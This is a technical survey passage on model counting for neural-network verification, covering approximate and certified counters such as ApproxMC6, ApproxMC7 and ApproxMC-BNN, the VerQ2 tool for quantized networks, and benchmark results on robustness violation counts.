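Yang and Meel (2023) reduced the number of trials without changing the solver's work within each trial. The older analysis treated all bad trials alike, whether their estimates were too low or too high. But the median is too low only if more than half of the trials are too low, and too high only if more than half are too high. The median is therefore much less likely to be wrong when each trial has a 20% chance of being too low and a 20% chance of being too high than when it has a 40% chance of erring in one direction.

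The main danger is underestimating the total because the chosen cell happens to contain unusually few solutions. Yang and Meel address this by rounding up small cell counts. For ε = 0.8, they treat any count below about 35.2 as 35.2.

In the earlier example with a million violations, if 14 constraints leave 25 violations instead of the expected 61, the old estimate is 25 × 16,384 = 409,600, below the lower limit of 555,556. Rounding raises it to about 577,000, which is within the limits. Yang and Meel chose the value to round up to so that rounding alone does not push an estimate past the upper limit.

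With this change, a trial's estimate at ε = 0.8 has at most a 15.7% chance of being too low and at most a 16.9% chance of being too high. The number of trials falls from 21 to 5 for δ = 0.1 and from 117 to 19 for δ = 0.001. For NPAQ's default of δ = 0.2, the same bounds give 3 trials instead of 9.

Yang and Meel compared the new counter with ApproxMC4 on 1,890 formulas, with ε = 0.8, δ = 0.001 and a limit of 5,000 seconds. The new counter solved 1,202 formulas and ApproxMC4 solved 998. On formulas that both solved, the new counter was 4.68 times faster on average.

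They also checked its estimates against exact counts from Ganak. The average error was 10%, far below the 80% that ε allows. This comparison covers only formulas that Ganak could solve, so it does not directly measure the error on harder ones. Four estimates slightly exceeded the upper limit, which Yang and Meel traced to a bug in Arjun, a program that simplifies the formula beforehand. The (ε, δ) guarantee is a theorem about the algorithm and does not cover mistakes in the code. Certified counters are designed to close this gap.

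### The versions of 2025

Yang and Meel call the counter ApproxMC6 in the 2025 journal version of the rounding paper. Lei and colleagues then evaluated its internal settings and found that the usual limit on solutions per cell had been chosen to simplify the correctness proof, not to save time. The limit keeps one quantity in the proof constant for every ε.

A higher limit makes each trial slower but more reliable, so fewer trials are needed. Lei and colleagues worked out which settings keep the guarantee valid, and their own version, FlexMC, searches those settings for the smallest product of the limit and the number of trials. This made ApproxMC6 between 1.65 and 2.46 times faster, depending on ε.

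ApproxMC7, the counter of Pote and colleagues, checks whether the chosen cell contains a solution instead of listing the solutions in it. It looks for the largest number m of parity constraints at which the cell still contains a solution, using one SAT call for each m it tries. Each constraint roughly halves the solutions that remain, so the total N should be near 2^m. The estimate is 2^m times a constant between 1 and √2 that depends on ε.

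For a formula with about 13,000 variables and ε = 13, the number of SAT calls drops from 336 to 17. On 2,247 formulas, including some from NPAQ's neural-network problems, ApproxMC7 solved 271 more than ApproxMC6 and was twice as fast.

The method works only for ε greater than 1, so its answer may be off by a factor of 2 even at its most precise. At ε = 13, it may be off by a factor of 14. That precision is enough to distinguish a violation rate of one in a million from one in a thousand, but not to rank two networks with similar rates.

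## Counters that reason about neurons directly and issue checkable results

In each trial, an approximate counter sends its SAT solver many queries, and for every query the solver must process all the clauses that encode the network, which can number in the thousands for a single wide neuron. Since 2020, researchers have built solvers that keep each neuron as one constraint. The newest also produces proofs that a separate program can check.

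### Two counters per neuron

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, extended the SAT solver MiniSat to accept a neuron's rule directly, and called the result MiniSatCS.

In unit propagation, a clause fixes a variable once all its other literals are false. For a neuron of the form "output = 1 ↔ at least k of n literals are true", the solver needs only t, the number of literals already true, and u, the number still unassigned. The table lists the rules, using the neuron x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 ↔ x₄ as the example, where k is 2 and x₄ is the output.

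| Output | Counters | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | t ≥ k | the output is 1 | x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give x₄ = 1 |
| unknown | t + u < k | the output is 0 | x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 give x₄ = 0 |
| 1 | t + u = k | all unassigned literals are true | x₄ = 1 and x₁ = 0 give x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1 |
| 1 | t + u < k | contradiction | x₄ = 1, x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
| 0 | t = k − 1 | all unassigned literals are false | x₄ = 0 and x₃ = 1 give x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 |
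| 0 | t ≥ k | contradiction | x₄ = 0, x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 |

For a single neuron, these rules are complete, meaning that if none of them applies, each unassigned variable can still take either value. When the solver assigns a variable, it only has to update the two numbers for each neuron that takes that variable as input.

MiniSatCS was more than 100 times faster than an unmodified SAT solver working on clauses. Jia and Rinard gained more speed by training networks to suit the solver, with many connections removed and low thresholds. In a convolutional network for MNIST, a penalty on high thresholds cut the average threshold from 148 to 2.7. The mean solving time fell from about 40 minutes (with some runs cut off at the one-hour limit) to 5 milliseconds, but test accuracy also fell, from 98.9% to 96.3%. Such training might make counting easier too, since each sparse neuron links fewer inputs,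 but MiniSatCS only solves yes/no problems.

Their encoding represents a pixel's grey level by a row of bits that adds up to the level, with the 1s required to come first. This order would matter for counting. Without it, level 1 on a scale from 0 to 2 could be either 10 or 01, and a counter would count the same image twice.

### Adding parity constraints

An approximate counter also needs its solver to handle random parity constraints. In *Engineering an Efficient PB-XOR Solver*, Yang and Meel (2021) extended RoundingSat, a solver that takes each neuron as two linear inequalities. They added Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations and applies here because a parity constraint is a linear equation modulo 2. The resulting solver is called LinPB, and the counter built on it is ApproxMC-PB.

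The simplest way of joining the two parts gained almost nothing. With 5,000 seconds per formula, it counted 804 of the 1,076 formulas from NPAQ's benchmark, while ApproxMC4, which works on clauses, counted 802. Yang and Meel traced the problem to the order of the steps. In their example, each false variable among x₁ to xₙ forces the next one to be false, and parity constraints require an odd number of true variables among x₁, x₂ and x₃, among x₄, x₅ and x₆, and so on.

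If the solver guesses that x₁ is false, the first three variables already break a parity constraint. But the simple version follows the whole chain before it checks any parity constraint, and it repeats nearly the same work after the next guess, so the total work grows with n². If the solver checks both kinds of constraint after every step, the work grows only with n.

Checking parity constraints that often is slow, though, and this version counted 892 formulas. The best version counted 912. It checks parity constraints late, but whenever one contributes to a contradiction, it stores the consequence as an ordinary inequality, which is quick to check from then on.

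ApproxMC-PB and ApproxMC4 draw the same parity constraints when they start from the same random seed, and in those runs they always returned the same estimates. This is good evidence that the clauses and the inequalities describe the same networks. Where an exact counter also finished, the average error was 3.7%, while the guarantee allows 80%.

### CryptoMiniSat-BNN

In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) returned to one constraint per neuron. They built these constraints into CryptoMiniSat, the solver ApproxMC normally uses, which already handles parity constraints. The new solver is CryptoMiniSat-BNN, and the counter that uses it is ApproxMC-BNN.

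Their worked example combines the neuron from the table with four other constraints:

x₁ ∨ ¬x₂

¬x₁ ∨ x₃

x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ = 1

¬x₄

The solver shows in five steps that no assignment satisfies them all:

1. Since x₄ is false, at most one of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ can be true.
2. The solver guesses that x₃ is true. Now t = 1 = k − 1, so the other two literals must be false, which makes x₁ false and x₂ true.
3. This contradicts the first clause, so x₃ must be false.
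4. The second clause then makes x₁ false, and the first clause makes x₂ false.
5. None of the three variables is true, but the parity constraint requires an odd number of them. There is no solution.

In step 2, the solver justifies its two inferences with the clauses ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ and x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, which follow from the neuron and ¬x₄. It can then learn from the contradiction as it does with ordinary clauses. For large neurons, it keeps these justifications short. If the threshold is 50 and 60 literals are true, it lists 50 of them, whereas MiniSatCS would list all 60.

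MiniSatCS and CryptoMiniSat-BNN both answered the yes/no question for all 960 robustness formulas in the benchmark of Baluta and colleagues. The slowest formula took MiniSatCS 309 seconds and CryptoMiniSat-BNN less than 75 seconds.

### Why a counter needs checking

Anyone can test a solution reported by a SAT solver by plugging in the values, but a report that no solutions remain gives them nothing to test. ApproxMC stops listing solutions when it receives such a report, so a false one lowers the count without any visible sign of an error.

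Yang and colleagues found such a danger in their own solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN. When a neuron's output is 0, the solver rewrites the condition as an "at least" condition. For the example neuron, "fewer than 2 of x₁, ¬x₂, x₃ are true" becomes "at least 2 of ¬x₁, x₂, ¬x₃ are true". The counters must then count the opposite literals, but the code kept watching the original ones.

On this neuron, the mistake could make the solver accept non-solutions or rule out valid solutions. Suppose x₁ and x₃ are both true. The rewritten condition has failed, but a counter that still counts x₁ and x₃ reaches 2 and treats it as satisfied, so the solver could accept an assignment that is not a solution. Now suppose only x₁ has a value, and it is false. This should bring the condition one step closer to being satisfied, but a counter with the old signs records a lost literal and forces x₂ to be true and x₃ to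 be false, which rules out valid solutions. The bug was hard to expose with ordinary testing and surfaced when Yang and colleagues ran the benchmark through their proof checker.

The earlier project to certify ApproxMC on ordinary clauses found similar problems. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* reports a bug in CryptoMiniSat's handling of parity constraints that the developers' routine tests with random inputs could not have found. ApproxMC also drew slightly biased random bits and could run forever on certain random seeds. The published proof of ApproxMC's guarantee omitted the condition that ε be at most 1, which one step requires. NPAQ's usual ε of 0.8 satisfies this condition.

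### What the certificate contains

The certified version of the counter, ApproxMCCert-BNN, writes a certificate along with its estimate, and a program called CertCheck-BNN checks it. Both programs build the parity constraints from the same random bits, so the certificate only has to record how many of them each trial used. For a trial that used m constraints, it contains:

- the number m;
- a list of at least 73 solutions that satisfy the first m − 1 constraints, which shows that m − 1 were not enough (this version adds one to the usual limit of 72);
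- a list of all the solutions that satisfy all m constraints, of which there must be fewer than 73.

CertCheck-BNN tests every listed solution. It then excludes the solutions on the second list from the formula and uses CryptoMiniSat-BNN to prove that no solutions remain. Extra parity constraints can only remove solutions, so these checks also establish that m is the smallest number that works. The certificate can therefore omit the search for m. With δ = 0.2, a count has nine trials and needs nine such proofs.

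The example in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* is a formula with ten variables and 180 solutions. In the first trial, 51 solutions are left at the end. The certificate lists them, and the solver proves that no others are left. The certified count is 184.

A proof that no satisfying assignments remain is a list of clauses ending in the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. Each clause must follow from the constraints and the clauses before it. To check ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ in the five-step example, the proof checker assumes that x₁ and x₃ are both true. The neuron then has two true literals, so x₄ would have to be true, but the formula makes it false. This contradiction shows that the clause is correct. The checker only has to count the neuron's true literals, so it doesn't need the neuron translated into clauses.

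To produce proofs, Yang and colleagues had to switch off some of the solver's simplifications, such as replacing one variable with an equal one inside a neuron, because their proof format cannot express them.

### What is proved and what is trusted

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove ApproxMC's (ε, δ) guarantee for any kind of Boolean formula that allows added parity constraints. Yang and colleagues therefore only had to define formulas with neurons and show that these allow such constraints. They generated CertCheck-BNN's code from this formal development. The separate program that checks the solver's proofs is verified down to its machine code, using the verified compiler CakeML.

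The counter and the solver need no verification. Whatever errors they contain, the checker accepts a count outside the tolerance with probability at most δ in a single run with fresh random bits. A user who retries with new random bits until a certificate passes loses this guarantee, since a faulty counter might produce valid certificates only in the runs where the count is outside the tolerance. Certification also does not make the estimate more precise.

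The guarantee depends on the random bits being fair, which no certificate can establish. It also doesn't cover the translation of the trained network into the formula. If someone rounds a threshold the wrong way or forgets the rule for ties, the count will still be certified, but it will be for a different network.

Native constraints do make this last gap smaller. In the clause-based approach, the translation of thresholds into clauses also happens before certification starts, so an error there would go unnoticed. In the format of Yang and colleagues, a neuron takes up one line, which lists its literals, its threshold and its output. The example neuron is

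b 1 -2 3 0 2 4 0

where b marks a neuron, −2 stands for ¬x₂, the first 0 ends the list of literals, 2 is the threshold and 4 is the output x₄. One can compare a line like this with the trained weights by hand.

### The comparison on 960 formulas

Yang and colleagues compared the counters on the 960 robustness formulas. Each counter had 5,000 seconds and 4 GB of memory per formula, and the approximate counters used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. The score in the last column is the average time in seconds, counting each unfinished formula as 10,000.

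| Counter | Type of count | Form of a neuron | Formulas counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBCount | exact | two inequalities | 0 | not given |
| Ganak | exact, with a stated probability | clauses | 424 | 6,248 |
| ApproxMC | approximate | clauses | 770 | 2,600 |
| ApproxMC-PB | approximate | two inequalities | 816 | 1,741 |
| ApproxMC-BNN | approximate | one constraint | 868 | 1,128 |

PBCount was likely to fail because it builds decision diagrams, which grow quickly when many neurons share the same inputs. Ganak did far better than in Yang and Meel's 2021 comparison, probably because this was a newer version. In that comparison, Ganak finished only one of 1,076 formulas, while the best exact counter, GPMC, finished 511.

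Of the three approximate counters, those that kept each neuron closer to its original rule finished more formulas. But the improvement is more in speed than in which formulas can be counted, since NPAQ, using ordinary clauses, finished 934 of these formulas when Baluta and colleagues gave it 24 hours for each.

The difference is much larger for certified counts. For these runs, the memory limit was 16 GB.

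| | Clauses | One constraint per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Counted, with a certificate | 663 | 832 |
| Certificate checked as well | 41 | 827 |
| Share of all 960 formulas | 4% | 86% |

On the formulas that both methods certified, the native method was on average 218 times faster at counting and checking combined. That average covers at most 41 formulas, presumably some of the easiest for the clause-based method, so the number of certified counts is the better measure of the progress.

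With clauses, the checker verified only 6% of the certificates within the limits. In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, the same kind of checker had handled 85% of the certificates for a broad collection of formulas from other fields. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the helper variables. The checker has to test each listed solution against every clause, so the certificate must give the values of all the variables, including the helpers left out of the count.

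The largest formulas in NPAQ's benchmark have about 3.5 million variables. For formulas of this size, nine trials with at least 73 listed solutions each produce at least 657 solutions, which contain 2.3 billion variable values. With one constraint per neuron, the widest network in the benchmark needs about 500 variables for its inputs and hidden neurons, plus a few for the output layer, so 657 solutions contain a few hundred thousand values.

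Results were similar for checking yes/no answers. Of the 125 formulas without a violation, the native solver and its checker certified 124. All 77 of CaDiCaL's clause-based proofs passed their check. RoundingSat produced 123 proofs, but its checker finished checking only 67.

### Exact counts as theorems

Other researchers are working on certificates for exact counts, which would not depend on random bits. *count-catcher* (2026) turns such a certificate into a theorem in the proof assistant Lean. Earlier tools could prove a count by listing all the solutions, which is impractical for large counts. As far as its developers know, count-catcher is the first tool to prove an exact count about an object inside a proof assistant without such a list.

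*count-catcher* also describes SCPOG, a certificate format by Bryant, Tan and Heule for projected counts, the kind NPAQ's formulas require. SCPOG's checker is formally verified. Such a certificate would remove both ε and δ from a network's certified violation count, but a counter must first find the exact count, and Ganak did so for fewer than half of the 960 formulas.

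## Counting when values have several bits

A binarized neuron has two possible outputs, so a single threshold describes it. A hidden neuron whose 8-bit values include four fractional bits has 128 possible outputs, from 0 to 7.9375, and the next layer's sums depend on which one it produces. The cardinality constraints and decision diagrams designed for binarized networks therefore do not apply to networks with multi-bit values. As far as Downing and colleagues know, their tool VerQ2 is the first to count violations in such networks.

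### Rounding as an inequality

A computer stores a fixed-point number as an integer, so with four fractional bits, 2.75 becomes 44. Multiplication doubles the number of fractional bits, so a product is a multiple of 1/256, and the network has to round it to a multiple of 1/16.

Suppose a neuron has weight 2.75, bias −1 and a single input x = 0.625. In steps of 1/16, the weight is 44 and the input is 10, so their product is 440 in steps of 1/256. The bias is −256 in those smaller steps, so the sum s is 184, or 0.71875. Converting back to steps of 1/16 gives 184/16 = 11.5. VerQ2 rounds halves up, so the neuron outputs 12, which represents 0.75.

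Counters for integer constraints accept linear inequalities but have no rounding operation. Downing and colleagues therefore express the rounded result as a condition on the unrounded sum. With four fractional bits,

rounded sum = n ↔ 16n − 8 ≤ s < 16n + 8

rounded sum ≥ n ↔ s ≥ 16n − 8

Now let x take the 17 multiples of 1/16 from 0 to 1, represented by the integers 0 to 16, and call any output of at least 0.75 a violation. In integer form, an input violates the property when 44x − 256 ≥ 16·12 − 8 = 184, which means x ≥ 10, so 7 of the 17 inputs are violations. Over the real numbers the count would be 6, because the output at x = 10 is 0.71875, which is less than 0.75. The rounding formula in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) would also give 6 because it rounds down, although the paper's text describes it as rounding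 to the nearest value.

Rounding the inputs matters too. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by 0. The output must be at least 2.7. For the input (0.749, 0.498) it is 2.745 over the real numbers, but they report 2.6867 with six fractional bits, a violation. The nearest number with six fractional bits is 2.6875, which is the result of cutting off the inputs' extra digits. Rounding the inputs to the nearest value gives 2.75, and the violation disappears.

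In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner found that a network can gain or lose robustness as the number of bits increases. A count at 8 bits therefore does not bound the count at 6 or 10 bits.

### Three branches per neuron

VerQ2 uses symbolic execution, a software analysis technique that runs a program on unknown inputs and splits into paths wherever the program branches. For each path, it records the conditions that an input must meet to follow it. In a quantized network, each hidden neuron has three branches, because ReLU sets the lower limit at 0 and the number format sets the upper limit at 7.9375, or 127 as an integer. The table shows these branches for the example neuron.

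| Rounded sum | Condition on s | Output | Inputs x |
|---|---|---|---|
| at or below the lower limit | s < 8 | 0 | 0 to 5 |
| at or above the upper limit | s ≥ 2,024 | 127 | none |
| in between | 8 ≤ s < 2,024 | new variable n, with 16n − 8 ≤ s < 16n + 8 | 6 to 16 |

The new variable n keeps the number of branches at three. Without it, VerQ2 would need a separate branch for each of the 126 values between the limits. Later layers use n as they would use an input, so their sums remain linear. Each input determines the value of n, so adding n does not change the count.

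The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Count the inputs in the region.
2. Write the next neuron's sum in terms of the inputs and the variables introduced so far.
3. For each of its three branches, use the solver Z3 to check whether any input can reach it. Drop the branch if none can, and keep it if Z3 cannot decide.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on every remaining path, up to the last output neuron. Then add the condition for a violation and count the inputs that satisfy the whole path.
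5. Add up the counts.

No input follows two paths, so no violation is counted twice. In the example, the largest possible sum is 44 × 16 − 256 = 448, so Z3 rules out the upper branch. The two remaining paths contribute 0 and 7 violations.

Output neurons have the same three branches, but with a lower limit of −8, since they have no ReLU. The limits make ties more likely, because two classes can both reach 7.9375. Downing and colleagues define the network's label as the class with the highest output, which doesn't specify the label when classes tie.

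With N hidden and output neurons, VerQ2 may need on the order of 3^N calls to Z3. For 70 hidden neurons and two outputs, that is about 2 × 10³⁴ calls. The actual number is far lower, because many neurons have only one possible branch when the region is small.

Two shortcuts reduce the calls further. VerQ2 tracks which signs each value can have, and this is sometimes enough to tell whether a branch is possible. For example, a sum of positive terms cannot be negative. VerQ2 also keeps one input that satisfies the current path. That input must follow one of the next three branches, so Z3 doesn't have to check that branch. Together, the shortcuts made VerQ2 1.43 times faster on networks for detecting Parkinson's disease and 1.13 times faster on networks for diagnosing breast cancer.

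### Four ways to count the inputs on a path

Downing and colleagues tried four programs for the counting itself.

**ABC** builds a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols and moves between a fixed set of states. For linear inequalities, it can read the binary digits of all variables in parallel, lowest digits first. Take x + y ≤ 2, where x and y have two bits each. The state is the amount still available, so the automaton starts in state 2. After each pair of digits, it subtracts their sum, halves the result and rounds down. The pair 00 leads to state 1, and 01, 10 and 11 all lead to state 0. Three pairs of high digits keep the total within the limit from state 1, but only 00 does from state 0. This gives 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6 solutions. As with a decision diagram, counting takes one pass, but each further inequality can multiply the number of states.

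**Barvinok** and **LattE** treat the inequalities as the faces of a polytope, a many-sided solid, and count the points inside it that have integer coordinates. Both use an algorithm of Alexander Barvinok's that represents each point by a power of a variable z. For the integers from 0 to 16, this gives

1 + z + z² + … + z¹⁶ = (1 − z¹⁷) / (1 − z)

The right-hand side stays short no matter how many points there are, and its value approaches the count, 17, as z approaches 1. For a general polytope, the algorithm builds a sum of such fractions from the corners. It runs in polynomial time if the number of dimensions is fixed, but here every "in between" neuron adds a dimension. That probably explains why neither program could count even simple paths within an hour.

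Z3 can count solutions by listing them one at a time, as ApproxMC does within a cell. The time this takes depends on the number of solutions, so VerQ2 uses Z3 to count violations, which are often rare, instead of correctly labelled inputs.

ABC found the size of each region in 0.01 seconds, while Z3 took up to 80 seconds. The two were closer on the paths. Downing and colleagues ran ten tests on each of 16 network sizes, with a limit of 600 seconds per test. The networks were trained to classify iris flowers from four measurements, two of which could take any of 17 values.

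| Hidden layers | Tests | Exact counts with Z3 | Exact counts with ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 33 |
| 2 | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 27 | 40 |

Downing and colleagues chose Z3 because its average time was lower than ABC's for every network size (49 seconds overall, compared with 265). But ABC finished all 100 tests on networks with two or three hidden layers, while Z3 finished only 75. Z3's average time was lower partly because it stopped early on some tests without completing them. On networks with three layers of 15 neurons, it completed one test in ten but averaged only 110 seconds.

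An unfinished count still gives a bound on the number of violations. Z3 lists violations, so its partial count is a minimum. ABC counts correctly labelled inputs, so its partial count gives a maximum. Running both would give a range that contains the true number.

### What VerQ2 can count

Every network in the experiments used 8-bit values with four fractional bits and had 15 to 70 hidden neurons. Downing and colleagues trained the networks in floating point and converted them afterwards.

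The two Parkinson's networks from the first section fall within this range. Network A has one hidden layer of 60 neurons and a test accuracy of 84.2%. Network B has two hidden layers of 15 neurons each and a test accuracy of 89.5%. B makes more errors than A in one region of 1,089 inputs but has a lower average violation rate over 11 regions. Counting errors in a region of that size doesn't require a symbolic tool, because a computer can run 1,089 inputs through such a small network in a fraction of a second.

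The main experiment used much larger regions. For each of 160 combinations of a Parkinson's network and a patient, 11 of the 22 measurements could vary by up to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each region contained about three to four billion inputs. Each test had a limit of 30 minutes. Downing and colleagues compared VerQ2 with exhaustive testing and with Provero, a sampling tool that decides with a stated confidence whether a rate is above or below a threshold. They extrapolated the time for exhaustive testing from the time per input. The table shows average times in seconds.

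| Result from VerQ2 | Tests | VerQ2 | Exhaustive testing | Provero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: no violations | 114 | 56 | 80,821 | 1,800 |
| Exact: some violations | 5 | 74 | 90,262 | 1,800 |
| Minimum number only | 41 | 1,088 | 91,523 | 1,715 |

When VerQ2 finished, it was more than a thousand times faster than exhaustive testing, but this comparison probably overstates its advantage. The extrapolated times for exhaustive testing amount to roughly 25 microseconds per input. A network with two layers of 15 neurons needs only 585 multiplications per input, so optimized testing code should be many times faster.

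The count was zero in 114 of the 119 finished tests, so VerQ2 worked mostly as a yes/no verifier in this experiment. It produced an exact count above zero in only five of the 160 cases. In one of those five, it found exactly 374 violations among 2.95 billion inputs, or about one in eight million. A few thousand random samples would be unlikely to include any of these violations.

Listing violations one at a time is impractical when they are common. If 1% of three billion inputs are violations, Z3 would have to find 30 million of them. In one unfinished test, VerQ2 had found 10,179 violations among 3.86 billion inputs, which gives only a lower bound of 0.00026% on the violation rate.

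Provero was less precise in the 119 cases that VerQ2 solved exactly. It used its full 30 minutes and narrowed the rate only to a range 0.00195 wide on average. In a region of three billion inputs, a range that wide leaves the number of violations uncertain by about six million, so it cannot establish that there are none. Provero did better in the other 41 cases, where its upper bound on robustness was lower than VerQ2's by 0.056 on average. If VerQ2's bounds were all as close to 1 as in the example above, Provero had found that at least 5.6% of the inputs were violations on average, while VerQ2 had established almost nothing. Downing and colleagues nevertheless consider the difference small.

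Downing (2023), in *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, had earlier compared the method with testing random inputs for the same length of time. The method did better in over half of the cases, either because it gave an exact result or because it found more violations.

### Translating the arithmetic into bits

The other route is to translate the arithmetic into a Boolean formula and use the counters for CNF. A bit-vector is a row of bits that a formula treats as a number, and "bit-blasting" replaces each operation on bit-vectors with a circuit. The leading tool for counting this way is CSB, which Shaw and Meel (2026) built from an existing bit-vector solver and the counters Ganak and ApproxMC.

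An adder becomes a chain of small circuits, each adding two bits and a carry. A multiplier for two w-bit numbers forms all w² products of single bits and adds them up. A network's weights are constants, which allows a simpler multiplier. For example, 44 is 101100 in binary, so 44x is 32x + 8x + 4x, which takes two additions of shifted copies of x.

The circuit's inputs determine the values of all its helper variables, so these variables do not change the count. Simplifying the formula could change it, because a yes/no solver may set a variable to one value if doing so does not affect whether a solution exists. The counter would then miss the solutions in which that variable has the other value. Shaw and Meel therefore switched off the solver's simplifications and used Arjun, a simplifier that preserves the count. Without Arjun, ApproxMC solved 473 fewer of their test formulas.

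One of their examples has four 6-bit numbers and the conditions a < 10, b < 30 and c + d = 8. The count projected onto a, b and d is 10 × 30 × 64 = 19,200. All 64 values of d are possible because bit-vector addition wraps around after 63; for example, d = 63 goes with c = 9. A quantized network instead caps sums at its largest value, so the formula must compute each sum with enough bits to avoid wrapping and then apply the limits explicitly. Henzinger and colleagues give the safe width for n inputs of k bits as 2k + log₂n + 1, which rounds up to 27 bits for 784 8-bit pixels.

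On 661 formulas from software analysis and cryptography, CSB finished 640 approximate counts and 418 exact ones within an hour each. SMTApproxMC, an earlier approximate counter that divides the solutions using arithmetic on whole numbers instead of parity constraints on bits, finished 111. None of the formulas described a neural network, and no one seems to have published a violation count for a quantized network from a tool of this kind.

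The closest tool is *QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021), which handles ordinary networks and decision trees. It writes the trained model as a C program, uses the model checker CBMC to turn the program into CNF, then runs a projected counter. The counters could not handle neural networks with more than 16 inputs. Each input in the graph experiments is a single bit, so the largest networks had 65,536 possible input combinations, few enough to test one by one. Downing and colleagues report that VerQ2 is faster than QuantifyML and handles larger networks.

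Dense layers are the likely obstacle here too. They are already hard for exact counters when each neuron has one bit, and wider values add long carry chains to the same connections. An approximate counter may be more promising, but a single count can require hundreds of solver calls, each of which is difficult.

Kim and McCamant (2017), in *Bit-Vector Model Counting using Statistical Estimation*, use each answer from the solver to update a probability estimate of the count, then choose the next query to be as informative as possible. Their method also handles floating-point formulas, but Shaw and Meel note that it lacks an (ε, δ) guarantee. Shaw and Meel (2025), in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains*, present *pact*, which accepts formulas that mix discrete and continuous variables and counts the discrete part. A network with quantized inputs but real-valued neurons would produce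 such a formula. *pact* finished 456 of 3,119 test formulas, compared with 83 for the best earlier counter.

### Exponentially wide numbers

Henzinger and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a violation exists is PSPACE-hard for quantized networks. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains NP and is probably larger. The same question for real-valued ReLU networks, with linear conditions on inputs and outputs, is NP-complete, so the theorem is evidence that quantization can make verification harder.

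The proof turns statements with "for every" and "there is" into networks. For example, the true statement "for every bit a there is a bit b with a ≠ b" has two cases, a = 0 and a = 1, so the network uses 2-bit numbers, with one bit for each case. One part of the network outputs the constant 01, which gives the values of a in the two cases. Another part passes on an input number, whose bits give the choice of b in each case. The output condition requires the two numbers to differ in every bit, which the input 10 achieves.

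The statement "there is a bit b such that for every bit a, a ≠ b" is false. Here b cannot depend on a, so the network repeats a single bit and outputs 00 or 11. Neither differs from 01 in both positions, so no input meets the condition. In general, some input meets the condition exactly when the statement is true, and deciding whether such statements are true is PSPACE-hard.

With k "for every" variables, there are 2^k cases, and each neuron's number needs 2^k bits. For k = 30, that is about a billion bits, but this width can be written in only 31 binary digits. The network's description therefore stays short while the width of its numbers grows exponentially with k.

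The proof also relies on an output condition that applies "and", "or" and "not" to every bit of a number, whereas robustness only requires comparing class scores. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are strictly more expressive than the linear inequalities used in most verification tasks.

The theorem therefore doesn't establish any extra hardness for an 8-bit network with an ordinary robustness property. Deciding whether a violation exists is in NP and counting violations is in #P, as with binarized networks, for which counting is already #P-hard. The practical difficulty comes from larger formulas and more branches.

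### How far the yes/no tools reach

Tools that only search for a violation can handle much larger inputs than VerQ2. Henzinger and colleagues tested a 6-bit MNIST digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 52,650 parameters. Their method decided all 99 test cases when each pixel could change by one step, and 54 of 97 when each could change by four.

Most of the improvement over earlier methods came from interval analysis, which computes the smallest and largest value each neuron can take and removes the branches that no value in that range can reach. The method solved 318 of 391 cases with every technique enabled, but only 88 when it did not remove branches. VerQ2 tracks only signs, so intervals might help it rule out more branches before it calls Z3.

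*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) translates a quantized network into an integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities over integers for which efficient commercial solvers exist. The translation uses at most four inequalities per neuron. The tool was about 100 times faster than the method of Henzinger and colleagues and could handle changes of up to 30 grey levels per pixel. If every pixel can change by up to 30 levels in either direction, the region contains 61^784 images, a number with about 1,400 digits. The networks had 4 to 10 bits per parameter and 858 to 894 neurons. The neuron counts appear to include the 784 pixels and ten outputs, which would leave 64 to 100 hidden neurons.

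So these networks do not have many more hidden neurons than the ones VerQ2 can analyze, but their inputs have 784 pixels that can vary instead of 11 measurements. Barvinok and LattE accept inequalities like QVIP's, but QVIP's contain hundreds of variables, and both programs already failed on VerQ2's much smaller paths.

Other yes/no tools handle even larger networks. Sena and colleagues verify a network's source code and report results in less than an hour for networks with hundreds of neurons. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) combines interval analysis with integer programming and handles networks more than twice as large as earlier tools could. When such a tool finds no violation, the count is zero and no counter is needed. When it finds one, estimating the violation rate of a network this size still requires sampling.

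## What counting has shown about robustness, trojans and fairness

In 2019, Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ to count violations of robustness, trojan and fairness properties. They trained BNNs of four architectures, which differ in their hidden layers. An architecture written 50-20, for example, has a hidden layer of 50 neurons followed by one of 20. All the counts use NPAQ's default settings of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2.

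### Flipping pixels

The robustness study used 30 random images from the MNIST test set, shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. For each image, it counted the nearby inputs that the network labels differently from the image. The table shows the average share of such inputs, with the number of images in brackets where some of the 30 runs timed out.

| Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
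|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 16.47% | 17.48% | 22.27% |
| 50-20 | 79% | 15.63% | 21.74% | 23.69% | 27.91% |
| 100-50 | 80% | 10.25% | 14.85% | 16.28% | 24.04% (26) |
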